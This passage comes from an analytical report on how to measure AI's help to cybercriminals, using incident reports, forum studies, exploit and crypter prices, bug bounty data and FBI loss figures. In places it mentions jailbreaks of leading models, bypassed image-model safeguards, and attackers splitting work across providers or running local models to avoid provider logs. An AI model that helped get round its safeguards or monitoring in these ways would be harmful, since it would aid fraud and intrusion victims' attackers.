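The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Act protects the confidentiality of companies' submissions and does not require the Commission to publish individual reports. New York's RAISE Act, due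 to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

Victims of cyberattacks have separate reporting duties. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule made listed companies disclose material attacks in public filings. These rules cover far more attacks than the AI laws do, but neither requires victims to report whether the attacker used AI. Adding a standard question about AI, with a space for the type of evidence, would take little effort and produce much better data, although many victims would have to answer "unknown".

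### When more attacks produce fewer reports

The number of AI-assisted attacks that investigators see is the true number multiplied by the share they detect. If that share falls fast enough, the number they see can drop even as the true number grows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted campaigns | 100 | 200 |
| Share that investigators see | 40% | 15% |
| Campaigns in the public record | 40 | 30 |

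In this invented example, the number of campaigns doubles, but the number in the public record falls by 25%. When the true number doubles, the public count still falls if the share of campaigns that becomes public drops by more than half.

Open-weight models could cause such a drop, because an attacker who runs a model on their own computer leaves no provider logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will switch if open-weight models become similarly cost-effective, if safeguards on commercial models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. The switch may already have begun, since the system Google described in November 2026 combined leading models with locally hosted ones. Attackers can also split an operation among several providers, so that each sees only a harmless-looking part.

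The same essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Many reported attacks never get an investigation thorough enough to reveal whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes a normal tool, investigators may also stop mentioning it, just as they wouldn't mention that an attacker used a search engine.

More investigators now look for AI in attacks, and more journalists write about it, which may account for part of the growth in Miessler's tally. Because visibility can change in either direction, the number of reported cases can rise faster than the number of attacks, or fall while attacks increase.

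Comparing two independent lists would help separate these effects. Suppose AI developers find 40 campaigns in their logs, incident investigators find 20 campaigns that used AI in their own cases, and 8 campaigns are on both lists. The developers found 8 of the investigators' 20, or 40%. If they found the same share of all campaigns that used AI, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. If the next year's lists have 30 and 20 campaigns with 3 in common, the developers' share has fallen to 15% and the estimated total has risen to 200.

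With so few matches, the estimate is rough. Two matches would give a total of 300 and four would give 150. Attackers who are good at avoiding both kinds of detection would make the estimate too low. The method works only if companies share enough detail to show when the same campaign is on both lists, and they rarely do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an exchange where model providers and other companies would pool such data.

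### Why publishers announce or stay silent

An AI developer that reports misuse shows customers and regulators that it monitors for it, but also invites lawsuits, raises questions about its safeguards and risks teaching attackers how it detects them. Google's May 2026 announcement carried little risk for the company because it did not think its own model was involved. Anthropic's cases concern its own product, so its admissions of failure deserve more weight than its claims about how powerful Claude is.

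Security companies want to publicise new threats, but the clients whose networks they investigate usually want silence. The companies also have little reason to publish negative results, because one that examined 500 intrusions and found no sign of AI would struggle to get attention for it, although the finding would be valuable evidence. The closest thing to such a result is Mandiant's statement that AI was not the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

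### What an audited sample would add

Publishers could remove much of this bias by letting independent auditors draw a random sample from all their cases. Suppose auditors examined 200 intrusions handled by several incident-response companies and found good evidence of AI in 30. They could report that AI took part in about 15% of the companies' cases, plus or minus about five percentage points. If they repeated the audit every year with the same rules, they could easily detect a doubling of that share.

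The auditors could also measure how often investigators see AI where there was none. They could mix in intrusions from before late 2022, when hardly any attackers had access to a useful language model, and remove the dates from all the cases. If investigators reported AI use in 5% of the old cases, the estimate for recent cases would fall from 15% to about 11%. Investigators might still recognize some old cases by the tools used and the flaws exploited.

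Governments have some of the expertise needed for an audit. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a system that searches anonymised, openly available usage data for signs of misuse. An audit would also need access to private data, including developers' logs and investigators' case files.

A random sample would mainly measure how much attackers use AI. Auditors could record how quickly attackers with and without AI reached their goals, but a difference could reflect skill, since more skilled attackers may be more likely to adopt AI. Following the same criminal groups before and after they adopt AI would come closer to measuring how much it helps them, although their targets' defences would change in the meantime.

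## Underground prices, exploit prices and bug bounties

Researchers can rarely observe criminal groups from the inside, but they can often see what criminals buy. Attackers and fraudsters pay for malicious software, fake login pages, stolen passwords and access to networks that others have already broken into. If AI gives them real help, it should change how much they will pay and what sellers can afford to charge.

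Prices appeal to forecasters because buyers and sellers risk money on what works. Someone who renews a paid tool after a month presumably finds it useful. Prices are also numbers, so a bet based on them is easier to settle than one based on a phrase like "novel technique". They can change within days, long before an investigator writes up a break-in. But a price can fall for opposite reasons, so a drop is hard to interpret on its own.

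### What a falling price can mean

Phishing kits are packages of fake web pages and code that criminals use to steal passwords. In a hypothetical market for them, buyers want 200 − P kits a month at a price of P dollars, and sellers offer P kits. As the price rises, buyers want fewer kits and sellers offer more. Supply equals demand at $100, with 100 kits sold a month. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

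| What changes | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Price | Kits sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 − P | P | $100 | 100 |
| AI makes each kit $40 cheaper to produce | 200 − P | P + 40 | $80 | 120 |
| Police action adds $40 to the cost of each kit | 200 − P | P − 40 | $120 | 80 |
| Buyers leave for ordinary chatbots | 160 − P | P | $80 | 80 |
| New buyers arrive | 240 − P | P | $120 | 120 |

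A fall to $80 could mean that kits have become cheaper to produce or that fewer people want them, and we can tell which only from the number of sales. Sellers' total income can't replace that number, because it is $9,600 both when production gets cheaper and when the police intervene.

Several things can also change at once. If production gets cheaper while buyers leave for chatbots, the price drops to $60 and sales stay at 100. If production gets cheaper while the police raise sellers' costs by as much as production costs fell, price and sales both stay the same, and an observer would conclude that nothing had happened.

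Even with both numbers, we would know whether supply or demand had changed, but not why. Production costs might fall because AI writes the kits or because somebody leaked the code of a popular one. A shrinking market for kits could be a sign of strong uplift, if buyers are leaving for a chatbot that helps them a great deal, but it could equally mean that criminals are giving up on phishing.

### What researchers find on criminal forums

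Academic researchers cannot apply this reasoning to completed sales because there is no long public record of them. They have mostly studied what people discuss and advertise on criminal forums.

The broadest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), supports the sceptics. Hughes, Collier and Thomas ran a keyword search on a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. Sellers often advertised "dark AI", meaning chatbots without safety rules that they had supposedly retrained for crime, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who said they had developed a widely reported product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could imitate.

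Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, reached a similar view of the period from January to July 2025. They chose 163 relevant threads from 21 forums, some of them open only to vetted members. The threads mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. Forum users were more interested in ordinary commercial models and in "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity. That was a fair description of early 2025, but models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about the present.

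Hughes and colleagues infer that AI has brought only small gains to the technical kinds of cybercrime, because almost no underground market has appeared for it there. When criminals found earlier methods useful, sellers soon offered tools, guides and services based on them. But the forum threads also suggest another explanation. When people asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, other users usually told them to get an ordinary AI company's agent. If anyone can buy a product from a mainstream company for a monthly fee, there won't be much of an underground market for it, however useful criminals find it.

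Beginners' complaints are better evidence for the sceptics. Many wrote that they couldn't get working code from AI because they didn't know what to ask for or how to fix the mistakes. Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to July 2026 and found that newcomers were still complaining. Forum users had widely adopted Claude for coding from January, but mostly for general programming. The complaints are hard to reconcile with Sperisen and colleagues' finding that an agent could complete RAND's hacking tasks with no expert guidance. Safeguards may explain part of the difference, since forum users said that jailbreaks for the leading models usually stopped working within days.

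In 2026, forum users also reported lower prices for software work and fewer jobs. In the table, prices and sales fall together when buyers leave, so these reports could mean that customers now write their own code with AI. They could also mean that AI has attracted more sellers, because each seller sees only their own orders. If 100 sellers share 1,000 jobs, they average ten each. If another 150 sellers join and the market grows to 1,500 jobs, the average falls to six, and sellers report less work even though the total has risen.

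### Counting talk about AI

Some researchers count how often criminals mention AI, which is easier than finding out what they pay. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud and hacking communities on one dark-web forum for 32 AI-related expressions. The data cover about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026. Mentions of AI rose roughly twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT but still made up only 0.3% of all content.

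The mentions were also uneven, with 62% coming from the hacking community and only eight in eight years from the communities for bank fraud and money laundering together. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals exchange knowledge. That seems much too strong, since AI appeared in about 1% of the hacking community's content and even less elsewhere. However, the forum doesn't host sales, and people who use AI to launder money have little reason to discuss it there.

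The security company Group-IB, which counts posts on a much larger scale, found about 298,000 replies to posts about AI abuse on criminal forums in 2025, compared with a peak of over 300,000 in 2023. Group-IB nevertheless describes AI as core infrastructure for criminals. Both could be true, because people talk most about a tool while they are learning to use it. Hughes and colleagues saw discussion of AI-written web articles decline steadily and thought this might mean the method had matured. But they also saw discussion of dark AI decline, apparently because the products were disappointing. Since discussion can fall whether a tool succeeds or fails, these counts do little to settle whether AI helps criminals.

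In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont proposes tracking a more specific measure, the share of malicious products whose sellers claim to use AI. This would be easy to repeat every month, but sellers can add the word "AI" to any advertisement or leave it out. Dupont and colleagues found a few who boasted that their code was *not* AI-generated, because buyers associated AI with unreliable software. The share could therefore fall even as more sellers used AI.

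### Fraud among sellers and hidden sales

Criminals often cheat other criminals. Sophos, another security company, spent weeks studying scams aimed at forum members. Dupont and colleagues found that many AI tools made for crime were fake or of little value. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a clear increase in sellers offering access to Claude that they did not have.

Fraud lowers prices even when the genuine products are good. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they will pay only what an average car is worth. Suppose a working tool is worth $500 to a criminal, a fake is worth nothing and 60% of listings are fake. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most $200. If better AI doubles the value of a working tool to $1,000 but hype raises the share of fakes to 80%, the buyer should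 still pay at most $200.

The police could cause the same effect on purpose. Dupont and colleagues recommend that they consider flooding criminal markets with bogus AI products to destroy buyers' trust. This might be good policing, but it would ruin the price as an indicator, and the police would have to keep it secret. Some forum posters are security analysts pretending to be criminals.

Advertisements show asking prices, not the prices buyers pay. Sundriyal and colleagues presume that buyers and sellers complete many deals through private messages or escrow services, which hold the money until the goods arrive. Activity may also be moving from forums to chat services such as Telegram and Discord. If so, public listings could become rarer while sales increase, and the sellers still on forums might be those who couldn't find customers elsewhere.

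The price of stolen or fraudulently obtained accounts for mainstream AI services is a misleading indicator of how useful criminals find AI. Dupont and colleagues quote an advertisement for premium accounts at about a third of the official monthly fee. The discount shows that some people want the service without paying full price, as many law-abiding users do. If thieves obtained more accounts, the price would fall even if criminals found AI more useful than before.

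### Products that might be more revealing

Services that sell AI assistance directly to fraudsters should be more informative. Sophos has seen advertisements for voice bots that can hold realistic phone conversations with victims, along with favourable reviews. Sellers can fake reviews, though, and Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of deepfakes in business fraud was mostly speculation. Repeat purchases would be stronger evidence. Many criminals pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record of transactions, and analysts have used these records to link scam revenue to AI vendors.

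Hughes and colleagues also propose using prices to measure how well safeguards work. Some sellers make sexualised images of real people without their consent, using models that have few safeguards or whose safeguards they have bypassed. If the price of these images stays high, the safeguards are probably making them hard to produce. In early 2026, Grok's image generator let ordinary users make such images, so the price should have fallen sharply. Hughes and colleagues don't report prices for that period, but someone with access to the forum archive could check. The result would show how easily people can misuse a model, which is related to uplift but distinct from it.

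The most promising product may be the crypter, a program that disguises malicious software so that antivirus products don't recognise it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 491 threads about crypters on one forum between January 2020 and August 2025. Antivirus companies soon learn to recognise each disguise, so sellers must renew it, sometimes daily. Customers therefore pay for a continuing service and can stop when it fails, which ties the price more closely to performance.

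Crypter prices would also test Anthropic's best argument, that AI agents can rebuild malware until security products no longer detect it. If many criminals can do this, renewals should become much cheaper, or customers should stop buying them. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of AI making one common kind of malware harder to detect. But crypter prices are hard to average because the services range from cheap automated ones to custom development and salaried staff. If the customers who pay the most moved to private channels, the average public price would fall even if the technology had not changed.

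Access to companies' networks is a less useful product to track because buyers want to get in and don't care how. *What Is a Bug Worth?* makes this point about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Stolen passwords, known flaws and zero-days are equally good to the attacker if they lead to the same result, so the cheapest route sets the price. Suppose a stolen password gets an attacker into a typical company for $500. If AI cuts the cost of using a new exploit from $5,000 to $1,000, attackers will keep buying passwords and the price of access will stay at $500.

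### Price lists for exploits

Exploit brokers buy code for attacking unpatched flaws and resell it, mainly to governments. Some brokers publish price lists, and journalists often quote them as if they were market prices. The highest listed prices are for exploits that take over a phone.

Security Affairs reported the 2019 prices of the exploit broker Zerodium, which for the first time offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* gives the broker Crowdfense's 2019 offer, and SC Magazine gives Crowdfense's 2024 prices. The Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer a hundredfold in 2023, as SecurityWeek reported at the time.

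| Broker | Year | Target | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | 2019 | Android phones | $2.5 million |
| Zerodium | 2019 | iPhones | $2 million |
| Crowdfense | 2019 | Either | $3 million |
| Operation Zero | 2023 | Either | $20 million (previously $200,000) |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | iPhones | $7 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | Android phones | $5 million |

Crowdfense's top price for an iPhone exploit rose by about 18% a year between 2019 and 2024. AI can't have contributed much, since models were still poor at hacking then. A likelier cause is that phones became harder to attack. Zerodium gave that reason for its high Android price in 2019, when it also cut its offer for one type of iPhone exploit "in accordance with market trends".

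AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* cites rising broker prices as evidence that better tools haven't made finding flaws a cheap commodity. AISLE sells vulnerability discovery, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is sensible for the most difficult exploits, but those prices rose before AI was good at hacking, so they aren't evidence of how AI has affected prices since.

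In principle, exploit prices could be unusually informative. They should fall if AI mainly helps attackers find flaws, and rise very steeply if Mozilla is right that defenders can use AI to find and fix nearly all the flaws in a product, because few would be left to exploit. A large, sustained change in what buyers actually paid for the same kind of Firefox exploit would therefore be strong evidence for one view or the other.

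It is hard to find out what buyers actually paid. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence in eight levels and counts only the top four as confirming a sale. Brokers' price lists are on the sixth level and forum asking prices on the seventh.

One criminal case shows how far actual prices can fall below advertised ones. A former executive of an American defence contractor stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. The contract for the first was worth about $240,000, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. SecurityWeek reports the US State Department's figure of $1.3 million for all eight. That is an average of about $160,000 each, less than 1% of the broker's advertised maximum.

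That comparison exaggerates the gap. The $20 million offer was for a complete chain of exploits that takes over a phone, but the US Department of Justice describes the stolen goods as exploit "components". A thief also can't easily seek competing offers. The total is uncertain too, since Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) quotes the US Treasury as saying the broker paid "millions of dollars".

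Reliable prices also become public very late. The executive made his first deal in 2022 and pleaded guilty in October 2025. The FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for help unlocking the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, but the public didn't learn who had supplied the method until 2021. The recorded price can also depend on who reports it, because intermediaries take a commission of about 15–17%, according to former brokers.

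Advertised prices depend on more than the cost of finding flaws. The Treasury sanctioned the exploit broker Operation Zero in February 2026, which made selling to it riskier. The broker may now have to offer more for the same exploit and will probably buy fewer. Anyone who saw only its price list might conclude that exploits had become scarcer. Price lists also serve as advertising. An offer of $20 million gets a little-known broker into the news, and the broker can still reject whatever sellers send it.

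### Bug bounties as administered prices

A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker pays for reports of flaws in its products. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bounty programmes for many companies, and they know how many reports arrive, how many are valid and how much each one earns. Underground markets have no comparable public record.

But the sponsor of a bounty program sets the rewards without bargaining. Suppose a company has $1 million a year for rewards and receives 500 valid reports, so it can pay an average of $2,000. If AI doubles the number of valid reports, the company must halve the average reward, find another $1 million or accept fewer reports. The average could fall to $1,000 even though each flaw is worth as much to a criminal as before.

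Bounty sponsors don't have to match what other buyers would pay. Hackett (2016), in *Broker Outbids Apple Bug Bounty Program by Hundreds of Thousands of Dollars*, reported an early example of a broker offering more than a bounty program. A researcher who accepts a bounty gets legal safety and public credit, while a broker usually wants secrecy and exclusive rights. Because the two payments are for different things, the gap between them doesn't measure how hard flaws are to find.

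According to BleepingComputer's *Google now offers up to $1.5 million for some Android exploits*, Google recently raised its reward for the most difficult attacks and reduced rewards for flaws that AI has made easier to find. The reductions are good evidence that Google thinks AI has had this effect, because a sponsor that pays too little risks losing valuable reports. But the average payout is hard to interpret, because it could rise or fall depending on which kind of report people send.

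### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has changed the number of bug reports much more visibly than the rewards for them. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor-quality AI output. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had suspended their bounty in January for the same reason. The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April.

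Larger sponsors followed. In July, GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). GitHub complained of reports that included no demonstration or described attacks that could not work. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) adds that Google's reviewers could not keep up.

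Incentives partly explain the bad reports behind these closures, which sceptics can cite as proof that AI produces rubbish. Suppose someone sends 100 AI-written reports at a cost of $2 each, and one of them earns $500, for a profit of $300. If a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends half an hour on each report, the sponsor pays $3,000 for reviewing and $500 for the reward. People will keep sending such reports even if 99% are worthless, so the failure rate reflects how cheap the reports are to write and is very weak evidence of what a skilled person can do with AI.

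The number of valid reports is more informative. The Financial Times' *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (2026) gives figures from one platform where submissions rose 76% in the year to March while the valid share stayed at 25%. Valid reports therefore also rose 76%, from 25 to 44 for every 100 submissions in the earlier year. Invalid reports rose from 75 to 132, and reviewers noticed those more. The usual account of "slop" leaves out the increase in valid reports.

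As with exploited flaws, the share of reports that are valid can fall while the number of valid reports rises, so anyone using bounty data as an indicator should ask for that number at each severity level.

Despite the flood of bad reports, some results are impressive. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that XBOW, an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in websites, reached first place on a bounty platform. This shows that an AI system can find many real flaws in live products, but leaderboards usually reward quantity as well as quality. For example, a person who finds 20 serious flaws worth 50 points each gets 1,000 points. An agent that finds 150 modest flaws worth 7 points each gets 1,050 and comes first, even if the person would consider none of them difficult to find.

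Contests with live demonstrations avoid the problem of false reports. At Pwn2Own, an annual series of hacking contests, participants must make their exploits work in front of judges. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that every team used language models somewhere in its work. Professionals evidently find AI useful, but the contest no longer has a comparison group of teams working without it. The organisers also change the targets and prizes, so the number of successful entries is hard to compare over time.

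### From defenders' discoveries to attackers' gains

Bounty hunters and attackers do some of the same work, so a tool that helps one will often help the other. If an AI agent can find flaws in a well-tested website, a criminal with the same agent can probably find them too. The number of valid bug reports is therefore good evidence for the weakest claim about uplift, which is that models can do part of a harmful task.

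Bug bounties provide only indirect evidence for stronger claims about AI's help to attackers. Bounty hunters have permission to test, so they can openly use the best commercial models. They can stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, whereas an attacker still has to avoid detection, reach something valuable and turn it into money. A successful report also usually leads to a patch, and VulnCheck found attacks on very few of the flaws that AI was credited with finding.

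If attackers already have enough software flaws to exploit, as Talos argues, making flaws easier to find will not increase the number of victims. AI that helped a gang search stolen files or negotiate ransoms could increase it a great deal, but bug bounty data would not show the change.

### Which series could be useful

No public series yet has a long, consistent record of both prices and quantities. Brokers' lists cover several years, but they lack sales figures and are easy to manipulate. Forum archives go back more than 15 years, but they record asking prices and miss private deals. A price rise or fall in any of these series should barely change a reasonable person's view of uplift.

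Bounty platforms are the closest to having the data forecasters need, and it can help that sponsors set the prices. In an ordinary market, price and quantity move together, and we have to work out whether supply or demand caused the change. If a sponsor keeps its reward and rules fixed, a rise in valid reports shows that people are willing to supply more flaws at the same price. Platforms could select 50 programmes, freeze their rewards and the range of products covered, and publish the number of valid serious reports quarterly.

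Apart from better discovery, a rise might come from products containing more flaws because AI wrote more of their code, or from publicity attracting more bounty hunters. The platforms could check the first by including some products whose code had hardly changed, and the second by counting reports per active participant. They would also have to publish the result whatever it was, because they sell AI-assisted security services and choose which statistics to release. The series would then measure how much AI helps legal researchers find flaws, with a lag of only a few months.

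For tracking criminal prices, a record of test purchases would be more useful than another count of advertisements. Police, or researchers working with them, could buy the same standard crypter service from a rotating sample of sellers every month, and record the price and how long the disguised malware went undetected by common antivirus products. If the price fell from $30 to $20 while the disguise went from lasting three days to lasting ten, the price would have fallen by a third, but the cost per undetected day would have fallen by 80%, from $10 to $2. A drop that large would support Anthropic's claim about evading detection much more strongly than the price alone, though the record would still leave out criminals who had stopped buying crypters because they could use AI instead.

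## Reported losses from fraud and cybercrime

Victims' losses are a more direct measure of harm than what criminals pay one another. Loss figures bear on the fourth and strongest claim about uplift, that total harm rises even after defenders have adapted. They are official, annual and very large, so both sides quote them. But they depend on what victims notice and choose to report, and most victims can't tell whether AI wrote the message that fooled them.

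### How a loss becomes a statistic

The best-known figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints from the public. The IC3 counts a loss only if the victim realises they were cheated, files a complaint and describes what happened. Victims can take months to realise this when a fake investment site keeps displaying profits. An FBI analyst may then review the complaint, assign it a crime type and adjust the reported loss.

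The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) applies the label "AI Related" when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label relies on the victim's description and doesn't require any evidence that the criminal used AI.

A count of scam reports that mention AI would include victims who heard a cloned voice, put their savings into an "AI trading bot" that never existed, or asked ChatGPT whether they had been dealing with a fraudster. The last two are common. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reports in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) that mentions of AI in scam reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, or about 13-fold if victims who used AI to look into a scam are excluded. Even the lower figure includes scams that only used AI as bait, and 17% of crypto scams with active websites claim to sell AI products.

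Other victims never learn that AI was involved, so the label can be too broad and too narrow at once. In this invented example, criminals use AI in 1,000 frauds out of 10,000, and 15% of victims complain:

| | AI used | AI not used |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Complaints | 150 | 1,350 |
| Share of complaints that mention AI | 10% | 2% |
| Complaints with the AI label | 15 | 27 |

The agency would report 42 AI complaints, or 2.8% of the total, although criminals used AI in 10% of all the cases reported. Moreover, 27 of the 42 complaints would involve no criminal use of AI. If news stories then taught victims to recognise deepfakes, so that 30% of complaints about crimes that did use AI mentioned it, the count would rise to 72 without any change in the crimes.

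### The FBI's figures for 2025

People reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI's AI label covered 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%). The FBI did not record this label in earlier years, so these data provide no baseline for judging whether AI fraud grew.

Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI losses, or 71%. Fake AI products are most useful as bait in these scams, so the figure probably includes many cases in which the criminals advertised AI but didn't use it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the whole $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

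The FBI draws a different wrong conclusion from the same number. It points out that investment scams took more than $8 billion in total, and says the gap between the two figures demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many victims probably don't, but the gap isn't evidence of that, because most investment complaints would also leave out AI if most of the scammers had not used it.

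AI use is most likely to be undercounted in business email compromise, the FBI's term for business email fraud. Only 135 of 24,768 such complaints mentioned AI, but victims can't tell from a well-written email whether AI wrote it. If the AI label overstates AI's role in investment fraud and understates it in email fraud, no single adjustment factor can correct the total.

The FBI's tables are also inconsistent. Each complaint is supposed to have exactly one crime type, but the breakdown of AI complaints by crime type adds up to 13,496, about 60% of the reported total. One table gives 7,623 complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, and another gives 8,712. Analysts may not have classified every complaint, and the FBI warns that its statistics can change. A bet on these data is ambiguous unless it specifies the exact table.

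Splitting the AI label on complaints into separate categories would help more than refining the totals. The complaint form could ask separately whether the criminal seemed to use AI, whether the scam claimed to sell AI, and whether the victim used AI to check it. The first answer would still often be a guess, but the other two kinds of complaint would no longer inflate the count of criminals using AI.

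### Losses before and after chatbots

Total reported losses don't depend on whether a case is labeled as involving AI, and the FBI has published them for 25 years. If AI gave fraudsters a large advantage, growth in losses might have sped up after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
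| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Reported losses grew faster before chatbots than after. This weakens the claim that AI caused the latest record, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. The pandemic moved much of life online in 2020 and 2021, and a cryptocurrency boom gave scammers a new pitch. Without AI, losses might have levelled off afterwards. Criminal services had also already reduced the skill needed for cybercrime. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) describes how ready-made tools and services opened it to organised criminals with relatively little technical expertise.

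Most of the latest increase in reported losses comes from a rise in the number of complaints. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, and the FBI received 1,008,597 in 2025, a rise of 17%. The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%. More complaints can mean more fraud or more willingness to report it, and criminals' behaviour alone is unlikely to explain some of the FBI's numbers. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. A change in how people fill in the form or how analysts sort the results seems more likely than a 17-fold surge in phishing aimed at one age group.

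Crime types have also moved very differently from one another:

| Crime type | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | Share of 2025 losses with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $653 million | $929 million | +42% | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | +103% | 0.9% |
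| Fake employment | $70 million | $363 million | +417% | 3.5% |

Losses from business email compromise barely rose in two years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI-written email has already caused a surge in losses. This fraud depends more than any other on fluent, personalised writing, which is what language models do best. However, companies may have got better at confirming payments by phone, and banks at freezing them. The FBI's recovery team, which handles many of these cases, froze 58% of the money at stake in the thefts it pursued in 2025. AI could therefore still be helping attackers, as in the earlier example where they need it just to keep up with defenders.

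Other American figures add little independent evidence. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 total for investment scams was $7.9 billion, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. Victims can complain to both agencies, so the totals overlap by an unknown amount, and adding them would count some losses twice.

Foreign figures are more useful, because criminals everywhere can use the same models. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counts losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. These losses fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, then rose 12% in the first half of 2025. Banks know about these cases because customers ask for refunds, so the series depends less on people's willingness to contact the police. Australian scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0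 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, which combines reports from several agencies and financial firms.

American losses rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024, while Australia's fell by about a third. Britain and Australia had both pressed banks to stop or refund fraudulent payments, and scammers may have turned to easier victims elsewhere. Whatever the reason, the differences between countries were large enough to hide a substantial effect of AI, whether it raised or lowered losses.

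### Scaling up for victims who stay silent

Because most victims don't report, some organisations multiply the official figures. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a Consumer Federation of America estimate that puts the true 2025 loss at $148.2 billion and the AI portion at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the calculation assumes that losses involving AI are under-reported at the same rate as other losses. It also carries over every fault in the AI label. The estimate provides no independent evidence of a trend, because its 25.8% growth rate is the FBI's own.

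Multiplying a loss figure also multiplies any error in it. The FBI's total for all internet crime in 2024 was $16.6 billion, of which about $9.3 billion involved cryptocurrency. Thomson Reuters mistook the total for the crypto scam figure and scaled it up to as much as $110 billion. The same method applied to $9.3 billion would give as much as $62 billion.

### Scams that pay AI vendors

Cryptocurrency payments provide evidence that doesn't depend on victims' guesses. Analysts who know which wallets belong to scammers and which belong to sellers of AI tools can use the blockchain, the public record of payments, to see which scammers paid which sellers. Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, has used this method to make the most quoted comparison in the fraud debate. Its head of cyber threat intelligence presented the results to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns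 Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026).

| | Payments to AI vendors | No visible payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Scams with links to AI vendors took about 4.5 times as much as scams without them, and Burns Koven treats this as a sign that AI makes scams larger and more persuasive. The data show that some very profitable scammers pay for AI, which is better evidence of use than a forum post. But the comparison doesn't establish that AI helped them take more, because scammers chose whether to buy the tools and large operations have more money to spend on them. Large operations also make more payments, so analysts have more chances to spot one that went to a known vendor.

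This selection effect could produce the whole gap. The next table describes 1,000 imaginary operations for which AI makes no difference to takings:

| | Small operations | Large operations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 100 |
| Takings of each | $500,000 | $5 million |
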